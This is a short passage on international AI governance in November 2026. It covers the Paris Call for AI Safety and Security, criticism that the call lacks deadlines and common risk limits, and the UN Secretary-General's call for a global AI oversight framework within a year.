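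International agreements are weaker. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Separate talks on autonomous weapons have until 2028 to produce a text.

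On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Even if they meet his deadline, they would not finish until late 2027, and national parliaments would then need more time to turn the framework into law.
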